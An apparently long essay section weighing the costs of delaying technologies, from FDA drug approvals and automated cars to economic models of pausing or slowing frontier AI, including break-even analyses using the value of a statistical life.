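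Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she delayed approval of thalidomide. She thought the safety data were poor, and early in 1961 she read a report that the drug could damage patients' nerves. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, which the company didn't have. Given what most doctors believed at the time, the delay seemed harmful, because people often died from overdoses of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, and thalidomide seemed almost impossible to overdose on. A cost-benefit analysis in 1960 might well have favored approval.

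Thalidomide led Congress to pass the 1962 law, but it is not a good reply to Peltzman, because Kelsey blocked the drug using the safety review that had existed since 1938. Peltzman measured the effect of the new requirement to prove that drugs work. A country can keep the safety review and still ask whether the proof requirement is worth its cost.

Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain in the early 1970s, shows how an estimate can change with hindsight. William Wardell, a leading critic of the FDA's slowness, estimated that it could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But it turned out to damage some British patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general sale in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type proved safe and effective after heart attacks, and Americans waited years for them. Whether that delay counts as a mistake depends partly on whether one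 judges it by practolol or by the other drugs.

### Waiting for nearly perfect automated cars

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from the research organization RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate in advance how many lives would be lost by delaying automated cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer, using hundreds of scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

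Suppose automated cars drive a tenth of all miles in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. If they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, they save 400 lives a year, and if they are 80 percent safer, they save 3,200. Waiting to allow them loses those 400 lives a year. It may also slow progress toward saving 3,200, because the cars improve with driving experience. This slower progress accounts for the largest numbers in the report.

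But the model leaves out the public's reaction to crashes. If a death caused by a mediocre automated car early in the rollout led to a ban that delayed the much safer version by one year, 3,200 more people would die, the same number that the mediocre cars would save in eight years.

Recent experience supports parts of the model. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that in 127 million miles of driving up to September 2025, its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. A rule that delayed these cars would have caused injuries. But Waymo reached this level through years of testing and simulation, without first putting large numbers of cars on the road that were only slightly safer than human drivers, so the choice between releasing cars that are 10 percent safer and waiting for 75 percent hardly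 came up. Those 127 million miles are only about 0.004 percent of what Americans drive in a year, so cost and technology have held back the benefits more than regulation has.

The worry about a backlash was partly right. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year, but Waymo kept growing.

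Another difficulty with the policy of allowing cars at 10 percent safer is that nobody can check beforehand whether a car meets that condition. In 2016 Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Proving a 10 percent improvement takes far more. The model assumes the regulator knows whether a car is safe enough, but a regulator in 2017 would have had to decide without knowing.

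### The cases nobody studies

Economists study the delay of mobile phones because mobile phones succeeded. They rarely calculate the cost of delaying a product that would have failed, and they usually can't measure a harm that a delay prevented. They can estimate the harm the United States avoided by not approving thalidomide only because other countries did approve it.

Suppose ten products each wait a year for approval. One turns out to be worth $10 billion a year, seven are worth almost nothing, and two would have done $4 billion of harm each before anyone stopped them. A study of only the successful product would estimate that the delay cost $10 billion. Across all ten products, the delay's net cost was $2 billion, because it also prevented $8 billion of harm. An official who couldn't tell the products apart in advance would expect each delay to cost $200 million, one fiftieth of the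 study's estimate.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Companies may never develop a product if they expect a long wait for approval, and those products are missing from the record too. Peltzman partly avoids both problems by counting all new drugs instead of starting from a famous one. Philipson and colleagues avoid some of the selection by including the drugs that went wrong. Their estimates are more useful than Hausman's for judging a general policy of caution, though his measurement of each service's value may be more precise.

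Officials have their own reason to favor delay, because the victims of a bad approval can be identified and appear in the news, while people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that earlier approval would have saved them.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The two AI cases suggest that a short restriction does little harm when people have substitutes. Italians had VPNs and Copilot, and Fable's users had Opus. Italy's ban still did measurable harm, even though ChatGPT had been out for only four months, and a ban would probably do more harm now that people have built their work around these tools. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had trouble repeating an experiment on programmers' speed because more of them refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. It had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, so reliance on AI is only part of the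 explanation.

Substitutes help less during a long freeze on frontier AI development, because people can't use a VPN to get a model that nobody has built. If only one country froze development, its people could still use foreign models.

The older delays were also easier to evaluate than an AI freeze would be, because people knew what the delayed products were and how they would be used, even though the size of the benefit was uncertain. When the FDA held up a heart drug, doctors knew which patients it was for, and British hospitals were already using it. When the FCC held up mobile phones, a network was already running in Tokyo. Nobody can list what a halted generation of AI models would have done, for good or for harm, and if the halt were worldwide, there would be no other country to compare with afterward.

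The finding that faster drug approval saved more life than it took also depends on being able to take a bad drug off the market. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on servers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot recall the copies.

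## How economic models of pauses value future AI

Economists who study pauses have to assume a value for future AI models. They often assume enormous benefits, such as growth five times as fast as today's or lives that last for centuries, and weigh them against a risk of catastrophe. Their conclusions about how much risk to accept range from almost any to almost none.

### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

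In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. He starts from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, and divides it by the 40 years a 40-year-old might still live. That gives $250,000 a year, roughly six times the average American's consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption costs 6 percent of consumption, and the extra growth brings 10 percent, so running the AI for another year is worth it. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the cost would be 12 percent and people should stop immediately.

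As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop developing AI when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption instead of six, because the gains and losses from continuing are then equal. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ.

With γ = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they consume 55 times as much as today and have faced a 33 percent cumulative risk of extinction. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, so people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a cumulative risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, they should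 stop after two and a half years, at a risk of 2 percent.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single one, which people face when they adopt the technology. If they survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. With γ = 2, the well-being from a year of life is

u = 7 − 1/c

Here c is consumption relative to today's, and being dead counts as zero. A year of life today is worth 7 − 1 = 6. With unlimited consumption it would be worth 7, so no amount of wealth can raise the value of a year of life by more than a sixth.

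To add up future years, Jones counts each one 2 percent less than the year before, with one point for impatience and one for the yearly chance of dying. A constant 7 forever is then worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. The term 1/c shrinks as consumption grows, and subtracts 1 ÷ (0.02 + growth rate):

without AI: 350 − 1/0.04 = 325

with AI: 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

Adopting AI is worthwhile if 341.7 times the chance of survival exceeds 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. It falls to 1.9 percent when γ = 3 and rises to 35 percent when utility is close to logarithmic.

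If AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, the 350 becomes 7 ÷ 0.015 = 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent, or 26.5 percent with γ = 3. Extra consumption could only close the gap between 325 and 350. Longer life adds whole years, each worth 6 or more, and extinction would take years away. Jones describes this gain and this loss as being "in the same units."

The table applies the same formula to other assumptions, with γ = 2. In the first row, growth is 0.7 percentage points above normal, the gain that Cowen found plausible.

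| Growth with AI | Mortality unchanged | Mortality falls by a tenth | Mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% a year | 1.1% | 6.3% | 26.6% |
| 10% a year | 4.9% | 9.7% | 29.0% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 11.8% | 30.4% |

In Jones's model, if AI halves mortality, it hardly matters whether growth is 2.7 percent or infinite. The most important benefit in the model is therefore lower mortality, which none of the surveys, price indices or productivity studies of AI measure. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also increases the population, and part of the gain is the well-being of these additional people.

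Of these inputs, only the value of a year of life comes from data on people's choices. Doubling that value to 12 times consumption lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 2.6 percent, and halving it raises the acceptable risk to 8.7 percent. Jones assumed the growth rate and the fall in mortality, and he calls the yearly extinction risks in the first model "completely made up."

A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In a version with unlimited consumption and almost no discounting, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't affect mortality, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the extra years of life also count for more.

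Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but a freeze only delays it. His numbers can also be used to value a delay. Suppose AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, and people could wait a year before adopting it, with ordinary growth and mortality in the meantime. With γ = 2 and no effect of AI on mortality, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.16 percentage points. If AI would halve mortality, the delay must lower the risk by at least about 0.6 points. A society that would accept a 29 percent risk rather than give up AI forever should therefore still wait a year to lower the risk by less than one point.

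Jones's model does not include safety research, so it cannot be used to estimate whether a year of waiting would remove that much risk. He notes that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though he points out that many would disagree.

### People who die while waiting

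In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and counts the people who would die before it arrived. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without an operation and may die during it.

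The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy rises as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

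Most of the 1,400 years are so far off that even modest discounting removes much of their value. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, remaining life is worth about 18 undiscounted years at today's death rate and about 33 at a 20-year-old's. This lowers the acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

Those thresholds assume that the only choice is to launch now or never launch. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. A year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, but 2.5 percent of the population dies during that year. The two almost cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a proportional gain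 of 10 percent, and the best wait is more than nine years.

The best length of time to wait also depends on how valuable life after superintelligence would be. The next table keeps the starting risk at 20 percent and has it fall by a tenth each year. The first four rows come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last applies that paper's basic model to the smaller gain in life expectancy.

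| Assumed benefit | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, no discounting | 8 months |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 2.6 years |
| The same, and life is twice as good | None |
| The same, but extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years |
| 60 years of life, no discounting | about 11 years |

The 1,400-year figure is based only on the low death rate of young people in rich countries. Nobody has evidence that AI could keep everyone at that rate, so the first and last rows are both guesses about the same technology.

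Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest after developers have a finished system to test and before they release it widely. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 5 or 10 percent a year before the system exists, 70 percent a year for the first few months afterward, and 25 percent a year for the following year. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop quickly, then pause for a few months to two years before release. In one example, where the risk starts at 20 percent and the technology would otherwise arrive in five years, the best launch date is 3.7 years before that default arrival date.

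On these assumptions, a frontier freeze today would come too early. But the whole argument depends on the rates of safety progress, which Bostrom chose for illustration. If research on today's models reduced the risk nearly as fast as research on the finished system, there would be much less reason to hurry to build that system.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to other countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. A temporary pause could become permanent.

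### Objections to counting only existing people

The calculation leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay of a few years would do little harm to people born a century from now. Counting them favors waiting if their lives would be good and extinction is the main danger. In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger from superintelligence against other dangers to humanity. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

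Adding up years of life also ignores who gets them. A deal that killed 97 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would pass the same test, because the average would still be 42 years per person. Few people would call that deal acceptable. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving less weight to extra years in a life that is already long.

People also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as safety for their children and a world that continues after them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that others would quote the calculation in favor of speed even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the paper's standpoint correct, but thinks it could be part of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the paper as an argument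 for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

A separate objection is that a freeze on frontier AI wouldn't stop medical progress. Researchers could still develop drugs with existing models, and with specialized ones if the rules allowed it. If that lowered death rates, fewer people would die during the pause. In one of Bostrom's examples with a 20 percent starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 3.3 years if mortality falls to its post-superintelligence level before launch.

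The number of deaths a delay causes also depends on how much of the lost time can be made up later. If a one-year delay makes every cure arrive a year late, it causes all the deaths those cures would have prevented in a year. It may cause far fewer if trials and manufacturing take ten years anyway and people use the delay to prepare for them. Bostrom expects most medical advances from AI systems just short of superintelligence to need long trials before they affect death rates.

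### Waiting in order to learn

Bostrom's pause gives time to make AI safer. Waiting can be worthwhile even if it only reveals how dangerous AI is. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, the chance to use that information has a value of its own. Their example was whether to develop a natural area or preserve it.

Suppose a company could publish the weights of a new model. The release has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing $100 billion in benefits, and a 20 percent chance of doing $300 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $80 billion − $60 billion = $20 billion on average, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. Now suppose waiting a year would reveal whether the release is safe, but would reduce the benefit to $90 billion if it is. The company would then publish only if the release is safe, so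 waiting is worth 80 percent of $90 billion, or $72 billion, on average.

If the company waited a year and learned nothing, publishing would be worth $12 billion. The other $60 billion is the value of being able to act on what it learns, which economists call quasi-option value.

Waiting is no longer the better choice if the company can withdraw the model after release. Suppose it offers the model only on its own servers and can switch it off after $30 billion of harm. Releasing now is then worth $80 billion − $6 billion = $74 billion, slightly more than waiting. The same benefits and uncertainty can therefore justify withholding a model's weights but not withholding access to it.

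Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built this idea into a model of the whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). A new technology raises productivity growth but may turn out to be harmful, and sectors that have adopted it may be unable to go back. People become more confident that the technology is safe the longer it goes without causing a disaster. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, starting where mistakes are easiest to reverse.

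They also found that when a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the potential harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, so that a more productive technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Finding that future AI would be twice as valuable therefore doesn't show that delay would cause twice the net loss, because the same abilities may also make the AI more dangerous.

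The result depends on where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it arrives over time. Joshua Gans studied the case in which people learn about a technology by using it, and learning this way generally favors faster adoption. A freeze on releases would stop such learning, though developers could still test models internally. A freeze on development would prevent developers from learning about more capable systems at all. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, because ending a delay can't undo the deaths that occurred during it.

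### What pacing would cost customers

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models two recent proposals for slowing AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that slower progress could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested four rules that a government could impose on AI companies:

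- They could pause capability research for a time and use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers.
- They could reserve minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- They could do AI research only with models that are, for example, nine months old.
- They could keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a ceiling, for example 1 percent per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

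Gan's model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. Without restrictions, this period lasts 18 months, and there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters put the risk much lower. The company in the model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

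Gan values a month of customer services as

√(quality × customers' share × total compute)

Gan assumes that value to customers grows with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute is worth only twice as much to them. Gan also assumes that quality rises tenfold over the 18 months, and did not estimate either assumption from what customers pay or say.

The policies Gan studies begin by putting all compute into safety research. The company then follows its original development path, only later. Because its total compute has grown by then, this takes a smaller share and leaves some compute spare. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The risk must also stay below a monthly ceiling. The risks in the table are based on the productivity of safety research in Gan's main scenario.

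| Policy | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | – | 75% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then spare compute shared with customers | 4.1% | about half | 8% |

The second policy cuts customers off completely for 30 months but loses only 13 percent of the value of services over five years, because full-speed services are worth almost 14 times as much over five years as over the first two. Most of the five-year value therefore comes after service resumes.

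The 13 percent figure is very sensitive to the square-root assumption. If customers valued services in direct proportion to quality and compute, the later years would count for even more, and the loss from the same 30 months would be about 3 percent. If every month of service were worth the same, the loss would be about 50 percent. No study has measured how the value of AI grows with compute, so the loss could be anywhere in that range.

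Calling this policy a pause can also be misleading, because it takes even existing models away from customers. If every company followed it, American consumers would lose the total value of AI. At the March 2026 survey's rate, that loss would be about $430 billion over 30 months, even if the value of AI stopped growing.

The first of the AI Futures Project's rules would do the opposite. If capability research paused at the start and customers got all the compute, up from 45 percent, the value of their services would immediately rise by almost half under Gan's formula. Customers on the unrestricted path would have better models, but would take about 13 months to become better off. A one-year pause would therefore leave customers no worse off until it ended. They would lose afterward, when each improvement arrived late.

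Gan reports lost services and risk separately, without converting one into the other. This may not matter much at a starting risk of 75 percent, since most people would give up 13 percent of AI services to avoid a probable catastrophe. If the starting risk were 5 percent, giving up the same share of services could reduce it by at most five percentage points. Deciding whether that is worthwhile requires valuing the services and the avoided risk in the same unit.

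It is also unknown how much protection a year of safety research provides. Gan calculates that if research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the main scenario, no policy can both stay under the risk ceiling and meet the 12-month deadline. The cheaper policy in the table is safe enough only if research is at least as productive as the main scenario assumes.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The first option leaves customers with less compute, and the second delays their access to better models. With a cap on the total services customers may lose, the best timing of safety research that uses their compute lowers a starting risk of 75 percent to 51 percent, and a starting risk of 25 percent to 14 percent.

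The cap on the loss is 11.5 percent of the services that customers would receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The same loss is less than 0.4 percent of the services they would receive over five years. A company that wanted the loss to look small could quote the five-year figure, and a critic of the policy could quote the 18-month figure.

The better source of extra safety compute depends on what happens to the research compute when development is finished. If it can all go to customers, they would get 95 percent of the total. Finishing late would then hurt them a lot, so it is better to take the safety compute from customers now. If none of it can, they stay at 45 percent, and it is better to slow capability research. The better choice changes at about 64 percent. For the same policy and the same danger, the choice therefore depends on whether chips built for training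 can also serve customers.

Like the first paper, this one measures services with an index other than revenue or GDP and contains no prices. One couldn't simply insert today's market price for AI services, because most of the services in the model come from systems far more capable than today's.

### Withholding a model's weights

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies a narrower restriction. A company has finished a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and must decide how to release it. It can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

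Withholding a model's weights delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A government or a large criminal group might steal the model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security team usually can't. In Commey's main example, skilled attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years, so withholding the weights delays defenders longer. But publishing them also helps unskilled attackers who would otherwise never find a substitute.

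Besides these security effects, each policy brings a yearly benefit from things like privacy, competition and local control. Commey sets this benefit at 0.08 units for controlled access, 0.17 for the defenders' head start, 0.34 for weights with safeguards and 0.40 for weights with almost no safeguards. Commey describes these values as illustrative, and the units don't correspond to dollar amounts.

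With these numbers, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.7 years. Publishing the weights with safeguards is a close second, but it beats controlled access only because it is assumed to bring larger yearly benefits. If that advantage were a little over half as large, the two policies would tie, and below that point controlled access would be better.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Weights with safeguards ranked first in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and weights with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. A wider range of assumptions raised the share for controlled access to 32 percent, and a narrower range lowered it to 8 percent.

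The assumed benefits of openness affect the result at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access ranked first in 31.5 percent of the cases with the smallest benefits from openness, but in only 6.5 percent of those with the largest. Someone who already favors keeping weights private, or publishing them, could get the answer they want by choosing the benefit numbers.

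Commey lists six quantities that researchers still need to measure, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes and how quickly access leads to working protection. The list omits the value of open weights to ordinary users, which may be easier to estimate than the others because many open models are already on sale. Lisk finds that OpenRouter customers mostly replace one open model with another, which suggests that they might lose little if a single release were withheld. They would lose much more if every company withheld its weights, because they couldn't switch to another new open model.

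## Putting the estimates into a safety decision

A government that restricts AI gives up benefits in exchange for less risk. The surveys and market studies give rough dollar figures for the benefits, but nobody has measured how much any restriction lowers the risk. An analyst can still use a break-even analysis to calculate how much a restriction must lower the risk to make up for the lost benefits. People can then debate whether the restriction is likely to lower the risk that much.

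### Three restrictions in dollars

The June 2026 order made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for nineteen days. Losing every AI tool for that long would have cost American users about $9 billion at the March 2026 valuation. They kept all the other models, so they lost only a fraction of that amount. The size of the fraction depends on how well those models could replace Fable.

Suppose 3 million Americans had started using Fable and each lost $53 a month without it, which is Caoui's higher estimate of what a year of progress by all AI companies was worth to the average user. Together they would have lost about $100 million, or roughly 1 percent of the $9 billion. The 3 million is a guess, because Anthropic has not published the number of Fable users. But even if all 115 million American AI users had lost money at that rate, the total would have been under $4 billion.

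For a one-year frontier freeze, the estimate multiplies Caoui's gain from newer models, $37 to $53 per user per month, by about 99 million users and twelve months. The result is $44 billion to $63 billion a year. It rests on several assumptions:

- The models that the freeze blocks would have added as much value as those released between July 2024 and July 2025.
- The $98 survey average that Caoui used to convert votes into dollars is right.
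- The freeze also stops improvements in style and variety. Caoui attributes 61 percent of the gain to more capable models, which comes to $27 billion to $38 billion. Leaving out the value of simply having more models to choose from lowers that to about $9 billion.
- The number of users stays at its July 2025 level. With the 128 million users of July 2026, the range is $57 billion to $81 billion.
- Developers catch up within a year after the freeze ends.

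The total loss depends heavily on the last assumption. If developers catch up within a year, it is $44 billion to $63 billion over both years. If users instead stay a year behind until the benefits level off, five years after the freeze began, it is $220 billion to $314 billion.

The latest survey suggests that new models add less than $37 to $53 to each user's monthly surplus every year. At that rate, the average valuation should have risen by $12 to $18 between March and July 2026, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it fell slightly, from $124.50 to about $119. New users may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Even if the roughly 13 million people who started using AI in those months had valued it at nothing, the average among earlier users could have risen by only about $8. However, each average has a margin of error of more than $10, and the $500 cap hides any gain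 to people who already valued AI at more than that.

Losing all AI tools for a year would cost users $183 billion, according to the July 2026 survey. This figure assumes that people meant what they said, that nobody's loss exceeds $500 a month, and that the twelfth month without AI is as bad as the first. It also leaves out everyone over 64.

### The value of a statistical life

To compare these losses with a risk of death, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. Much of the evidence comes from wages, because employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs.

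Agencies use somewhat different figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out a method that raises the value each year with prices and real incomes, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The calculations below use a round $10 million.

There are about 340 million Americans. Lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point would prevent 3.4 million deaths on average, worth $34 trillion, which is a little more than the country produces in a year. The general formula is

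break-even cut in risk = lost benefits ÷ (population × VSL)

| Restriction | Lost benefits | Deaths it must prevent | Cut in everyone's risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable withdrawn for 19 days (3 million users) | $100 million | 10 | 0.000003 |
| One-year freeze, developers catch up within a year | $44–63 billion | 4,400–6,300 | 0.0013–0.0019 |
| One-year freeze, a year behind until benefits level off | $220–314 billion | 22,000–31,000 | 0.006–0.009 |
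| No AI tools for a year | $183 billion | 18,300 | 0.005 |

Using $14.2 million instead would lower all of these thresholds by about 30 percent.

The freeze in the second row breaks even if it prevents as many deaths as cutting one year's road deaths by 11 to 16 percent would. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the freeze only has to lower that chance to about 0.998 percent.

The June order concerned cyberattacks, which mostly cause financial damage rather than deaths. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage. If the order lowered the chance of one such attack by one percentage point, it was worth its $100 million cost. It may have achieved much less, since Anthropic found that older models could reproduce the exploit that prompted the order.

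A restriction can fail to meet even a low threshold, because it can also increase the risk, for example by moving development to less careful companies or countries. Suppose a freeze has a 60 percent chance of lowering everyone's risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the freeze lowers risk by 0.002 points, which barely covers the cost in the second row. If the chances are even, the average effect is zero, and no estimate of consumer surplus is low enough to justify the freeze.

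### Why the VSL fails for large risks

The VSL describes what people pay to avoid small risks, and multiplying it by a large risk soon gives sums nobody could pay. The table shows the most that someone who spends $56,000 a year would pay, within one year, to remove a risk of death. It assumes that each doubling of her spending adds half as much well-being as the previous doubling, as in the middle case of Jones's growth model.

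| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 |

She would pay more in total if she could spread the payments over many years, but never more than her lifetime wealth. Her willingness to accept (WTA) has the opposite problem, because it may have no upper limit. She might take $100 to bear a 0.001 percent risk, but perhaps no sum would persuade her to accept a 10 percent risk.

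The VSL works well for the three restrictions because their break-even thresholds are small, but it works badly for pricing the whole danger. At the VSL, a 5 percent risk of extinction comes to $170 trillion for Americans alone. That is more than five years of national output, so the figure can't be read as what they would give up to avoid the risk.

The VSL is also based on risks that people face separately, so it doesn't count the future people who would never be born if everyone died together. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify spending on prevention without counting them. They object that an argument based on future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more than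 governments do now.

### How much Jones would spend

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025): if AI development goes ahead, how much should people spend on making it safer? He starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

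If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, spending that much over the period would take 5 or 6 percent of GDP a year. But the spending would be worthwhile only if it removed the whole risk.

Jones therefore models how risk responds to spending:

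risk = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−k·X)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The constant k sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the main case, the danger comes after ten years, δ₀ is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

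In the model, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the starting risk is only 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share is 29.5 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including starting risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

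These shares appear much too high for the assumptions behind them. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in decades of consumption, which understates the spending by a factor of ten.

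When both are measured in years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending nothing would also be best in most of the simulations. At a starting risk of 5 percent, however, the best amount in the corrected model would still be about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

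The correction changes how effective the spending has to be, but not the $100,000 figure. Whether a freeze is worthwhile also depends on how effective it is. A freeze that costs $63 billion uses about 0.2 percent of GDP. If it reduced risk at the rate Jones assumes for the first dollars of safety spending, it would lower the risk by about 0.0007 percentage points, less than half the reduction needed to break even. Jones chose that rate for illustration, and a freeze could easily do better or worse.

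### Trillions against quadrillions

Much of the US economy now depends on AI investment, which some people see as a reason not to slow down. The economist Wolfers (2026) replies in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* that the whole investment amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. He weighs growth faster than any in history, with longer lives and more leisure, against the survival of humanity. He measures these stakes in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so he wouldn't be troubled if some investors lost trillions in 2026.

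The quadrillions are easy to confirm. At $10 million per life, 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion and everyone on Earth comes to about $80 quadrillion. Reaching quintillions requires counting future generations or assuming that people become far richer.

Wolfers is also right that the investment is a poor measure of what a freeze costs. Companies can't get back money they have already spent, whatever the government decides. A freeze gives up future benefits from the data centers, but many of them could still run existing models for customers during the year.

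But if the benefits of AI are also in the quadrillions, delaying them is expensive. If the blocked systems would have doubled the country's output, for example, getting them a year late would cost about $31 trillion. To justify that cost, the freeze would have to lower everyone's risk by 0.9 percentage points, roughly 500 times the threshold based on consumer surplus. Wolfers's comparison therefore supports ignoring investors' losses, but it doesn't settle whether to slow down.

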